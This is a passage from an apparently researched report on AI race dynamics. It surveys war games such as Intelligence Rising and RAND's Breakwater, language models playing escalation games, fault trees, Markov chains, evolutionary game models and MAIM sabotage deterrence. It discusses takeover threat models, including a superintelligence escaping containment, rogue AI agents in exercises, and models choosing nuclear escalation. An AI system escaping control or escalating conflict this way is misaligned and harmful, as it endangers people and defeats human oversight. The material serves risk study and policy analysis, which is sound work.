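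China, meanwhile, was secretly building up its hacking strength. It nearly won under a rule that rewarded any team with a big enough lead in one kind of power. To stop China, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, but Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China emerged with a decisive strategic advantage. It spent years checking its AI before using it to make Chinese rule permanent.

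On the graph of Leader and Rival, this path runs from mutual restraint through "Leader races alone" to war and then to domination. A company ended the restraint, although its government had meant to permit only a smaller violation.

The path also depended on the rules. The American players wanted to stop Alphabet but had already used both of their actions for that turn. Alphabet's player would have preferred to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret moves worked. China attacked because the research was public, so explaining the rules better might have prevented the nuclear war in the game.

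### What recurs across 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held from September 2020 to July 2024. It relies on the structured recollections of three facilitators. They were encouraged to fill in a form after each game, describing what happened and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements. They did so for 17 games.

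For the study, a fourth author, who had not run the games, gave each facilitator their own old forms as a reminder. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three broad questions, then met to group them. Nobody coded transcripts or counted outcomes across all 43 games, so "most games" in the study means most games as the facilitators remember them.

Several of the storylines they describe would change the graph of Leader and Rival:

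| Recurring storyline | Consequence for the graph |
|---|---|
| Teams spy on each other and steal technology | Rival's own government can use the thief's arrow from "Leader races alone" to "mutual race" |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI at about the same time | A race needs an ending with more than one winner |
| Companies and governments form blocs along national lines | Treating each country as one actor becomes more accurate |
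| Companies praise safety to governments but neglect it internally | A government may believe it is in mutual restraint while its own developers race |
| A government that is falling behind uses military force | War becomes more likely when one side is clearly ahead |

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers have become more worried about governments using force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The facilitators also saw that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI down without stopping it and made relations between the teams less stable. A government considering export controls would need to weigh both effects.

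The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete. Coordination did not guarantee a good outcome, though, and players repeatedly had trouble making agreements last. A team could also get lucky without coordination. In the game described above, China's AI turned out safe on the roll of a ten-sided die, although much of the United States was in ruins by then.

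### Players, facilitators and rules

Many of the players know the subject, though they are not national leaders. At least 39 of the 43 games included some people with expert knowledge, and in at least ten, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. People who know about AI may still not know how a government behaves in a crisis. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what a US president wants, but many had little idea of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory does.

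The evidence about China's behaviour is probably the weakest. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. None of the in-person games was in China, so China's moves in the games mostly show how Western players expect it to act.

Players may also be kinder than the people they represent. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. The person who played China in the game above expected the others to want a happy ending and planned to exploit this.

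The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and the limit of two policy actions per turn slows governments further. The reported result that companies outpaced governments in most games therefore partly reflects the rules. The players' choices within those rules are better evidence. Governments could have regulated early, but they mostly waited for problems to appear.

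One of the American players pointed out that a single team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams could not all win. That rule alone could turn cautious people into competitors. Since the players' bias and the rules' bias have opposite effects and nobody has measured either, it is hard to tell whether the games make a race look more or less likely than it is.

The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study, and they decided how free-form actions turned out, including in some cases how safe an advanced AI was. They regularly compared notes between games, so their recollections are not independent. The study discloses all of this. The designers' main safeguard is a discussion after each game, in which the facilitator reveals what was hidden and players can object to rulings. This can catch an implausible result, but only after it has shaped the rest of the game.

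The designers argue that four teams are enough because a few companies and their governments hold most of the power over AI, so adding other actors might change little. They still think a war game with more actors would be worthwhile. None of the four teams represents criminals or open-source groups, so testing the routes that run through them would require a larger game.

Avin and colleagues also cite experiments on role play as a forecasting method. Experts and novices predicted decisions in real conflicts badly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and interacted, the groups' decisions matched the real ones much more often. This is a good argument for playing a conflict out instead of thinking it through alone. But the experimenters could check the predictions because those conflicts had ended, and a race to AGI has no known outcome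 to check against yet.

Forty-three games can also miss rare disasters. If a path to catastrophe occurs in 5% of games and the games are independent, the chance that it appears in none of the 43 is 0.95<sup>43</sup>, or about 11%. For a path that occurs in 1% of games, the chance is 65%. The games are more useful for finding arrows that an analyst has overlooked, because a path only has to occur once to show that somebody could think of it.

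### Games about preventive attack

Intelligence Rising lets players attack each other, but RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a game built around that decision. In the game, Breakwater, the United States or China may try to slow the other's AI programme through preventive action. This can be a cyberattack, military force or any other attack on the rival's AI industry that goes beyond normal peacetime statecraft. The attacker may want to secure a lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first.

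RAND wants to know under what conditions competitors would take such action, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. On a graph, these questions concern when a government would follow the arrow from a race to an attack. A belief that AGI is one year away could change the answer even if nothing else about the state differed.

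RAND presents what it has learned from early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses". Players can be observed attacking, but any explanation of why they attacked is a hypothesis, which RAND could test by changing one condition and running the game again. The idea that the real governments would do the same is also a hypothesis, and more games with the same kind of players would do little to settle it.

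*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes other RAND exercises, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief may not have caused their preference, since people who already favour a hard line may find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently.

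Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series simulated a meeting of senior US security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. This fits the danger of mistaken blame described earlier, in which Leader blames Rival for a criminal attack and starts racing.

The AI Futures Project runs exercises based on *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one in which about a dozen people took roles that included the US president, the whole AI safety community and a rogue AI. Someone who played in two of the project's exercises reported that the humans won easily when the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, because it led a successful pause. When China's government had those qualities instead, the AI systems won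 easily, which the player attributed to China having less leverage. With only one game of each kind, the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if the government of the leading developers controls the most important arrows.

### Language models as players

A war game takes people hours, but language models can play it hundreds of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models tested entered an arms race in general military power rather than AI, even when the game began without a conflict and disarmament would have brought other benefits.

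*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models. However, models differ greatly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

The designers' instructions may explain some of the escalation. Rivera and colleagues gave each nation goals, which for some included overturning the existing order. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes an experiment in which two model-run nations set their own agendas and avoided war in a border crisis. They avoided it again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

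Time limits also matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. No model chose to give way or withdraw. The reversal is consistent with the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, in which restraint breaks down if governments know which round is the last. However, it is only weak support for that result, because there were so few games and the crises had nothing to do with AI development.

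*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put models into an AI race, using a game that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with human players and extending it to as many as five players. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied leaders share them. Unsafe choices also earn more points in each round. But a winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose unsafely.

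The game's formulas give these average payoffs for two players who never change their choice:

| Player's choice | Opponent's choice | Payoff at 10% maximum risk | Payoff at 60% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 |
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |

At a 60% risk, playing unsafe in every round against a safe opponent is worse than playing safe. But in a nine-round race, one unsafe round is enough to win and carries only a 6.7% risk of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 103. Players therefore have a reason to cut safety slightly, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Restraint depends on the opponent noticing and responding in time.

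Pham and colleagues found no common strategy among the seven models they tested. Models that made unsafe choices about equally often could react quite differently to an opponent's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the score or miscalculate the expected payoff. Rewording the game sometimes changed their choices.

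Language models are poor substitutes for people in such games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated US–China crisis and, according to Payne's summary, found the models significantly more aggressive. The models' moves would, however, be direct evidence about a race in which governments let similar models make or shape decisions.

### Where the games and the formal models disagree

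Katzke and Futerman argue that a losing government has reason to attack. Intelligence Rising gives this some support, since governments that were behind sometimes attacked. They did not always attack, however, and teams often negotiated, which fits poorly with the simplest of Root's models, where the United States and China choose once and end up sabotaging each other. Teams that meet again every turn have more reason to cooperate, as in the repeated game. Their agreements broke down when somebody saw a chance to get far ahead.

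The games give less support to the assumption that a race has one winner. Armstrong, Abraham, Roussel and their respective colleagues all build it into their models, but in Intelligence Rising several teams sometimes reached the top level together. If governments expected this, coming first would be worth less to them and they would have less reason to race. But players usually learn that the finish is close only after they have raced.

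The games are also evidence against treating a country as a single actor. Alphabet broke an agreement that its own government had led, a move that an analysis of only the two governments' preferences would have missed. The game showed how quickly an agreement between governments can fail if a company defies its government, but it could not show how likely a real company is to do so, because the designers had given companies their own teams.

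In the four-worlds model, the outcome depends on how far the fear of extinction restrains a leader. No game has tested this, because the players don't die if the AI turns out badly. One of the American players in that game realised that survival should have mattered far more than which team won, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The team backed Alphabet's attempt to build AGI, knowing that it might kill everyone.

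## How can probabilities be put on the paths?

A war game can reveal a path that nobody had drawn, but a few dozen games can't show how likely that path is. Most written maps don't give probabilities either. Someone choosing between a treaty and better security still needs to know roughly which would lower the danger more. Engineers and biologists have methods that can help, though all of them need numbers that nobody has measured.

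### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the outcome an analyst wants to avoid, called the top event, and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one in which the top event is a superintelligence taking control from humanity and causing a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

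- AI that repeatedly improves itself can become superintelligent.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold. An OR gate joins alternatives, any of which is enough. For example, developers could build a seed AI from a new design, by emulating a human brain or in some other way. If the events below a gate are independent and have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the formulas are:

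- AND: p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>
- OR: 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

If a catastrophe requires all six conditions and each has a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%, whereas three alternative routes with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities themselves because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain.

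Human decisions appear in the tree as arrows that change the probability of an event. A review board could make it less likely that anyone builds a seed AI. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the board to each type of project, since a board could probably stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerges from existing networks. The tree doesn't include rivals' reactions to these decisions, so it can show what a review board would achieve if nothing else changed, but not whether a foreign competitor would speed up.

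Sometimes the analyst doesn't know whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, developers could take safety measures before the AI starts improving itself, while it does so, or both. If either set of measures is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both sets fail, so the gate is an AND. If both sets are necessary, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. If each set has a 50% chance of failure, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% with the AND gate and 75% with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum mark such places "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version of the gate a probability.

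The formulas also fail when events share a cause, as they would in a race. Suppose a race is 50% likely. In a race, there is an 80% chance that developers build a seed AI, an 80% chance that containment fails and an 80% chance that attempts at safe goals fail. Without a race, each chance is 20%. Each event then has an overall probability of 50%, so the AND formula gives 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 12.5%. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 26%. The OR formula overestimates instead, giving 87.5% when the correct figure is 74%. The remedy is to calculate the tree once with a race and once without, then average the results.

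A fault tree can supply the probability for one arrow in a graph of states, but it can't replace the graph because it doesn't show the order of events or let the world return to an earlier condition. Barrett and Baum's tree covers only loss of control, so other causes of catastrophe, such as misuse and war, must be added. If loss of control has a 5% chance in a year of racing, misuse 3% and war 2%, and the three are independent, an OR gate combines them into a 9.7% probability for the arrow from a race to catastrophe.

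### A wider network of uncertainties

A Bayesian network handles shared causes by giving each cause its own node. The analyst then specifies how likely each event is for every combination of its causes. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk in a similar way. The map covers the routes to high-level AI, how suddenly capabilities might improve, whether training could produce systems that pursue their own goals, how much safety research would help, and how people could lose control. The project's software can take probability estimates for the nodes.

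An arrow in a Bayesian network means that learning about one node should change the estimate for another. It doesn't have to represent a decision or even a cause. The network also can't contain cycles, so to show a race leading to restraint and back again, the analyst has to add new copies of both nodes for every year.

The MTAIR team could not simply ask experts for probabilities, because the experts disagreed about what the questions meant. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team describes asking people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. The team calls long-term forecasts in this field "extremely unreliable" and plans to include that unreliability in the model as a factor that reduces confidence in every result. It also accepts that the map may be more valuable than any probabilities assigned to it.

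A later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to extract such networks from written arguments. This saves labour, but a probability extracted from an essay is still only its author's guess.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a graph of states with a probability on every arrow. The probabilities on the arrows leaving each state, including any arrow back to the same state, add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the world reached it.

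The following example simplifies the graph of Leader and Rival by merging all the states with racing into one. The numbers are invented.

| State this year | Race next year | Restraint next year | Catastrophe | Safe settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Restraint | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Let x be the probability that a world now in a race eventually ends in catastrophe, and y the same probability for a world now in restraint. A racing world has a 0.70 chance of still racing next year, when its prospects will again be x. It has a 0.15 chance of moving to restraint, where its prospects are y, and a 0.10 chance of immediate catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to restraint, which gives two equations:

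- x = 0.70x + 0.15y + 0.10
- y = 0.15x + 0.70y + 0.02

The second equation simplifies to y = 0.5x + 0.067. Substituting this into the first gives x = 0.49, so y = 0.31. A world that starts in a race spends on average 4.4 years racing and 2.2 years in restraint before it reaches an end state. As a check, 4.4 × 0.10 + 2.2 × 0.02 is also about 0.49.

A yearly risk of 10% during the race therefore becomes an eventual risk of nearly half, because the race often continues and restraint often breaks down. Restraint has a yearly risk of 2%, and most of its eventual risk comes from falling back into a race.

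The analyst can now compare policies. If the world starts in the race, doubling the yearly chance of moving to restraint, from 0.15 to 0.30, lowers the yearly chance of staying in the race to 0.55 and the eventual risk from 0.49 to 0.40. Halving the yearly chance of relapse, from 0.15 to 0.075, raises the chance of staying in restraint to 0.775 but lowers the eventual risk less, to 0.45. If the world starts in restraint, halving the chance of relapse is more effective. It lowers the risk from 0.31 to 0.24, while doubling the chance of leaving a later race lowers it to 0.27.

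### Developers who copy the winners

The Markov chain above takes its probabilities as given. A group of researchers around The Anh Han at Teesside University instead derives them from payoffs, using evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread. Developers in these models compare their results with others' and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best move as in the static models described earlier.

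In the basic model, from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developers compete in pairs over W rounds of development. There are three strategies:

- **Safe:** always take precautions, which cost c per round.
- **Unsafe:** never take precautions, and develop s times as fast.
- **Conditionally safe:** take precautions in the first round, then copy the opponent's previous move.

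The two developers share a market worth b in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. A developer that never takes precautions loses everything with probability p. The model also includes a chance that others discover unsafe work, but the example below leaves this chance out.

With values that the group often uses (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100), the average payoffs per round are:

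| Developer | Opponent | Payoff if p = 10% | Payoff if p = 60% | Payoff if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 137 | 61 | 15 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 69 | 31 | 8 |

At a 60% risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Conditional safety makes little difference in such a short race, because a developer that copies its rival responds a round late and the unsafe developer keeps its lead.

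Suppose that 100 developers are all safe and one of them switches to unsafe development. A developer with payoff f<sub>A</sub> copies one with payoff f<sub>B</sub> with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(f<sub>B</sub> − f<sub>A</sub>)</sup>), where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. The newcomer's strategy may die out or spread to everyone. The chance that it spreads to everyone is the fixation probability:

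ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>Z−1</sup> Π<sub>j=1</sub><sup>i</sup> e<sup>−βd(j)</sup>)

Here Z is the number of developers, and d(j) is how much more the newcomers earn than the others when there are j newcomers. When β is 0, payoffs don't matter and ρ is 1/Z, which is 1% for 100 developers. With β = 0.1 and the payoffs for a 60% risk, ρ is about 65%. The chance that one safe developer converts an unsafe population is practically zero.

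If newcomers are rare, each newcomer's strategy takes over or dies out before the next newcomer appears. The race can then be drawn as a small graph in which each node is a uniform population, such as "everyone is unsafe", and each arrow is labelled with a fixation probability divided by the number of other strategies. This graph is a Markov chain without end states, and its stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends at each node in the long run. In the example with only safe and unsafe developers, the population spends almost all its time at the "everyone is unsafe" node.

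That share is better read as a sign of which behaviour competition rewards. It is not the probability that a real race turns out unsafe, because the model repeats the race indefinitely, and a developer that has a disaster loses only its earnings before everyone carries on. A real race to superintelligence may happen once, with a handful of leading developers instead of 100.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

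In a short race the prize is so large that the analyst can ignore the profits from each round. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. Safe development also spreads more easily than unsafe development if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, which divide races into three zones:

| Risk of disaster | What is best for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
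|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful, because it delays the prize |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

When more than two teams race, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

If the prize is instead very far away, at a million rounds, profits along the way matter more than the prize, and safe and conditionally safe developers do best. If the risk is low, they can be too careful, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking and reducing monitoring.

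This advice depends on the model's definition of welfare as the developers' average payoff. An extension spreads the damage of a disaster among the developers in the race but still leaves out the public's losses. The table therefore puts a 30% risk of extinction in the same zone as a 30% risk of losing a company's investment. Although the investment risk may be worth taking, nobody should conclude that regulating the extinction risk would be harmful.

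Regulators also have to know which zone they are in, and early in a technology's life they usually don't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes getting around this by letting developers promise each other to be safe. Only those who break the promise face a penalty, which slows their development. Developers who refuse to promise are free to take risks, but others then have no obligation to be safe towards them. In the model, this preserves beneficial risk-taking and produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. The freedom to opt out would be much harder to defend if one uncommitted developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

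### What uneven networks change

In the basic model, every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues found less unsafe development in networks where a few developers have far more rivals than the rest. The effect is stronger when a developer's rivals also compete with each other. It depends on the uneven number of rivals, because a regular grid in which every developer has four rivals gives almost the same results as the basic model.

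A likely reason is that a hub adds up its earnings from many contests, so its neighbours tend to copy it. An unsafe hub then earns less once its neighbours are also unsafe, while a safe hub gains from having safe neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races where safety was best for the group, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe development. In long races, fixing only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone safe. The intervention also suppressed beneficial risk-taking.

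The benefit of uneven networks largely disappears when the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, which might be reasonable if competing in more markets costs more. Nobody has established whether AI companies are better described with or without this division, so controlling only a few companies may not be enough. In short races, the networks reduce the need for regulation but don't remove it.

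### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent models from the same group add the people who use AI. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a developer less often, since checking takes effort. Suppose a customer is worth 4 to a developer per round, safety costs 1 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.5. If users never check, a safe developer earns 3 per round and an unsafe one 3.5. If users check and leave after the first bad experience, the unsafe developer averages only 0.35 per round over ten rounds, less than the safe one. But once every developer is safe, users can save effort by not checking, and unsafe development earns more again.

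A penalty of 2 would prevent this, because an unsafe developer would earn only 2 even from users who never check. But penalties alone are not enough. If nobody uses AI, a safe developer bears the cost of safety and earns nothing. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: nobody adopts AI and developers are unsafe, people widely adopt unsafe AI, or people widely adopt safe AI. The last outcome requires penalties above the cost of safety, and checking must be cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally.

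Journalists can do some of the checking. In the model of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), media coverage makes developers safer by threatening their reputations. This fails if the reporting is unreliable, or if access to it or safety is too expensive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the game to regulators, who also need an incentive to do their job. Earlier work by the group found that users must base their trust on how well regulators perform. These models fit consumer products better than a race between governments, since a country can't protect itself from a foreign superintelligence by refusing to use it.

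The group has also compared its theory with how real people behave. For the experiment with 338 players, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. When players strongly tend to imitate successful ones, the most common strategy is "always unsafe" at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60%, and "conditionally safe" at 90%. Two players who both use the new strategy stay unsafe, so behaviour should change sharply between 60% and 90%.

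The players showed no such change. The model fits their behaviour better when imitation is 200 times weaker (β of 0.01 instead of 2) and players try random strategies more often. But with two adjustable parameters and only three levels of risk, a good fit is weak evidence that people choose strategies this way. Pham and colleagues use the model only as a rough benchmark for language models, because these follow prompts rather than copy the strategies of successful players.

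*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises evolutionary models of AI development for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context. It points out that developers also cooperate, for example on shared safety tests. Adding users and journalists to the models answers part of this criticism, but modellers then have more payoffs to estimate.

### Where would the numbers come from?

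Nobody has data on most of the transitions, because no race to superintelligence has ended and no agreement to stop one has lasted or collapsed. A few years of survival are also weak evidence about the danger. If a race had a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through three years without one would be 73%. If the yearly chance were 2%, it would be 94%. Three safe years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Even that inference calls for caution, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

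An analyst could estimate the probabilities from past arms races and treaties, but would have to decide which ones resemble an AI race. The probabilities would also change as AI improved. A separate table for each year can represent this, but it requires many more guesses.

Expert judgement is easier to obtain for narrower questions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks built by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. SaferAI broke each attack into steps and asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker with a given AI model would be to complete each one. Work on one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. SaferAI acknowledges that it treated the steps as independent and has not yet checked the results against real incidents. A reader objected that experts would probably do better if asked directly for the total damage. Cyberattacks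 happen every day, so data can eventually settle that dispute, but most arrows in a graph of an AI race can't be checked this way.

SaferAI defends imperfect numbers with a precedent from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic study of reactor accident probabilities. Critics attacked its estimates, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the danger than the dramatic ones regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with minor failures. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but a weaker one for trusting the numbers in a model of an AI race, because engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves.

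An actor's next move may also depend on its history. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Those who chose it at the start also tended to choose it later, even after controlling for the opponent's last move and the players' positions. These findings were exploratory, and the early choice may reveal what kind of player someone is rather than cause later behaviour. Either way, a chain that records only "race" or "restraint" omits information that would help predict the next move.

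An analyst can account for history by splitting nodes, for example by separating a first race from a second one that follows a broken agreement. Suppose that after an agreement breaks down, distrust cuts the yearly chance of returning to restraint from 0.15 to 0.05. In the earlier example, the eventual risk from a first race rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and the risk from restraint rises from 0.31 to 0.36. The risk from a second race is 0.59. The change is modest for a first race, but a government deciding whether to break an agreement would be comparing 0.36 with 0.59. If the analyst splits too many nodes, though, each one describes a history that has never occurred, and there is even less evidence for its probabilities.

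### Comparisons that hold across many numbers

Changing just one input, the yearly chance of catastrophe while racing, greatly changes the figure of 0.49, so the figure is less precise than it looks. The table shows the eventual risk from a race for three values of this input. The chance of staying in the race adjusts so that each row of the chain still adds up to 1.

| Policy | Yearly catastrophe chance 2% | 10% | 20% |
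|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Halve relapse from restraint | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Double the chance of leaving the race for restraint | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Halve the yearly catastrophe chance while racing | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The risk ranges from 0.21 to 0.65, but the policies stay in the same order, and in this four-state chain that order doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Let e be the yearly chance of moving from race to restraint, r the chance of relapse, K the chance of reaching either end state from a race, and M the chance of reaching either from restraint. If a world starts in a race, the odds that it ends from restraint rather than from a race are eM to K(r + M). Doubling e doubles these odds, while halving r raises them by less than a factor of two. Doubling the chance of leaving the race is therefore better than halving the chance of relapse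 whenever restraint is more likely than a race to end well. Algebra also shows that halving the danger of the race is always at least as good as doubling the chance of leaving it.

Some comparisons are less robust. For a world already in restraint, halving relapse and halving the danger of a later race are almost equally good at a yearly risk of 10%. Halving the danger is better at 2%, and halving relapse is better at 20%. An analyst who doesn't know the yearly risk should report that the choice depends on it.

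Even the robust ranking assumes that each policy changes only one thing. A safer race may give governments less reason to leave it, and halving one probability may be far harder than doubling another. The ranking also fails if restraint is the more dangerous state, for instance because rogue actors keep improving their AI while careful governments do not. People can argue about these specific claims about how the world works without agreeing on whether the risk is 21% or 65%.

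## Can threats or agreements lead out of a race?

In the Markov chain above, a racing world has a 15% chance each year of moving to restraint, but the chain doesn't specify who makes that move. It matters whether one government can make it alone, what that government needs to know about its rival first, and whether anyone can reverse it later. A government can threaten its rival on its own, but an agreement needs both governments and usually some way to check that each complies.

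### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The best-known plan based on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive strategic advantage. Since everyone can foresee this, nobody should try for one. On the graph of Leader and Rival, the path has four steps:

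1. Leader makes a bid for dominance, for example by letting AI systems do all its AI research without people.
2. Rival detects the bid.
3. Rival threatens to disrupt the project and, if Leader carries on, does so. The disruption can range from covert interference with training to physical damage.
4. Leader's project falls back, and neither country is far ahead.

If the threat works, Leader never takes the first step.

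In the original illustration, every attack leads to catastrophe. MAIM adds a milder attack that leads back to a balance. Rival can't respond to Leader's bid for dominance once it has succeeded, but would want to respond with sabotage before then.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that would survive one. A saboteur doesn't need such weapons because it acts before the rival's AI is ready. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most developers have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But the victim may then blame the wrong country, which could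 start a different conflict.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because threats or attacks will stop it. The recommendation is to work toward a world in which the United States and a rival country advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation reckless.

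Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists competitiveness and nonproliferation as the other parts of the strategy, alongside deterrence. Competitiveness means not letting others get to superintelligence first. Nonproliferation means preventing the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities and of things like advanced chips, largely because terrorists could use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Threats of sabotage can't achieve nonproliferation, because a terrorist group with a downloaded model has no large data centre to lose.

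The two parts can also conflict. In a reply to critics, someone who worked on the strategy said that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the countries. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also creates another copy for criminals to steal.

### Can Rival see the bid?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built cheaply. A rival would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, and a breakthrough could come too fast for it to react. Spying also raises tension,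 since an agent who can judge how close a project is to superintelligence can probably steal from it too.

If Rival misses a bid, it could end up dominated, but a false alarm could lead it to attack a harmless project. For example, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid. Each government may also fear that the other is about to attack over a false alarm, and that fear gives it a reason to attack first.

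Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is fairly weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The cases also differ because a research programme can get gradually closer to superintelligence, without the clear break that an attack on a power grid involves.

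### Would sabotage restore the balance?

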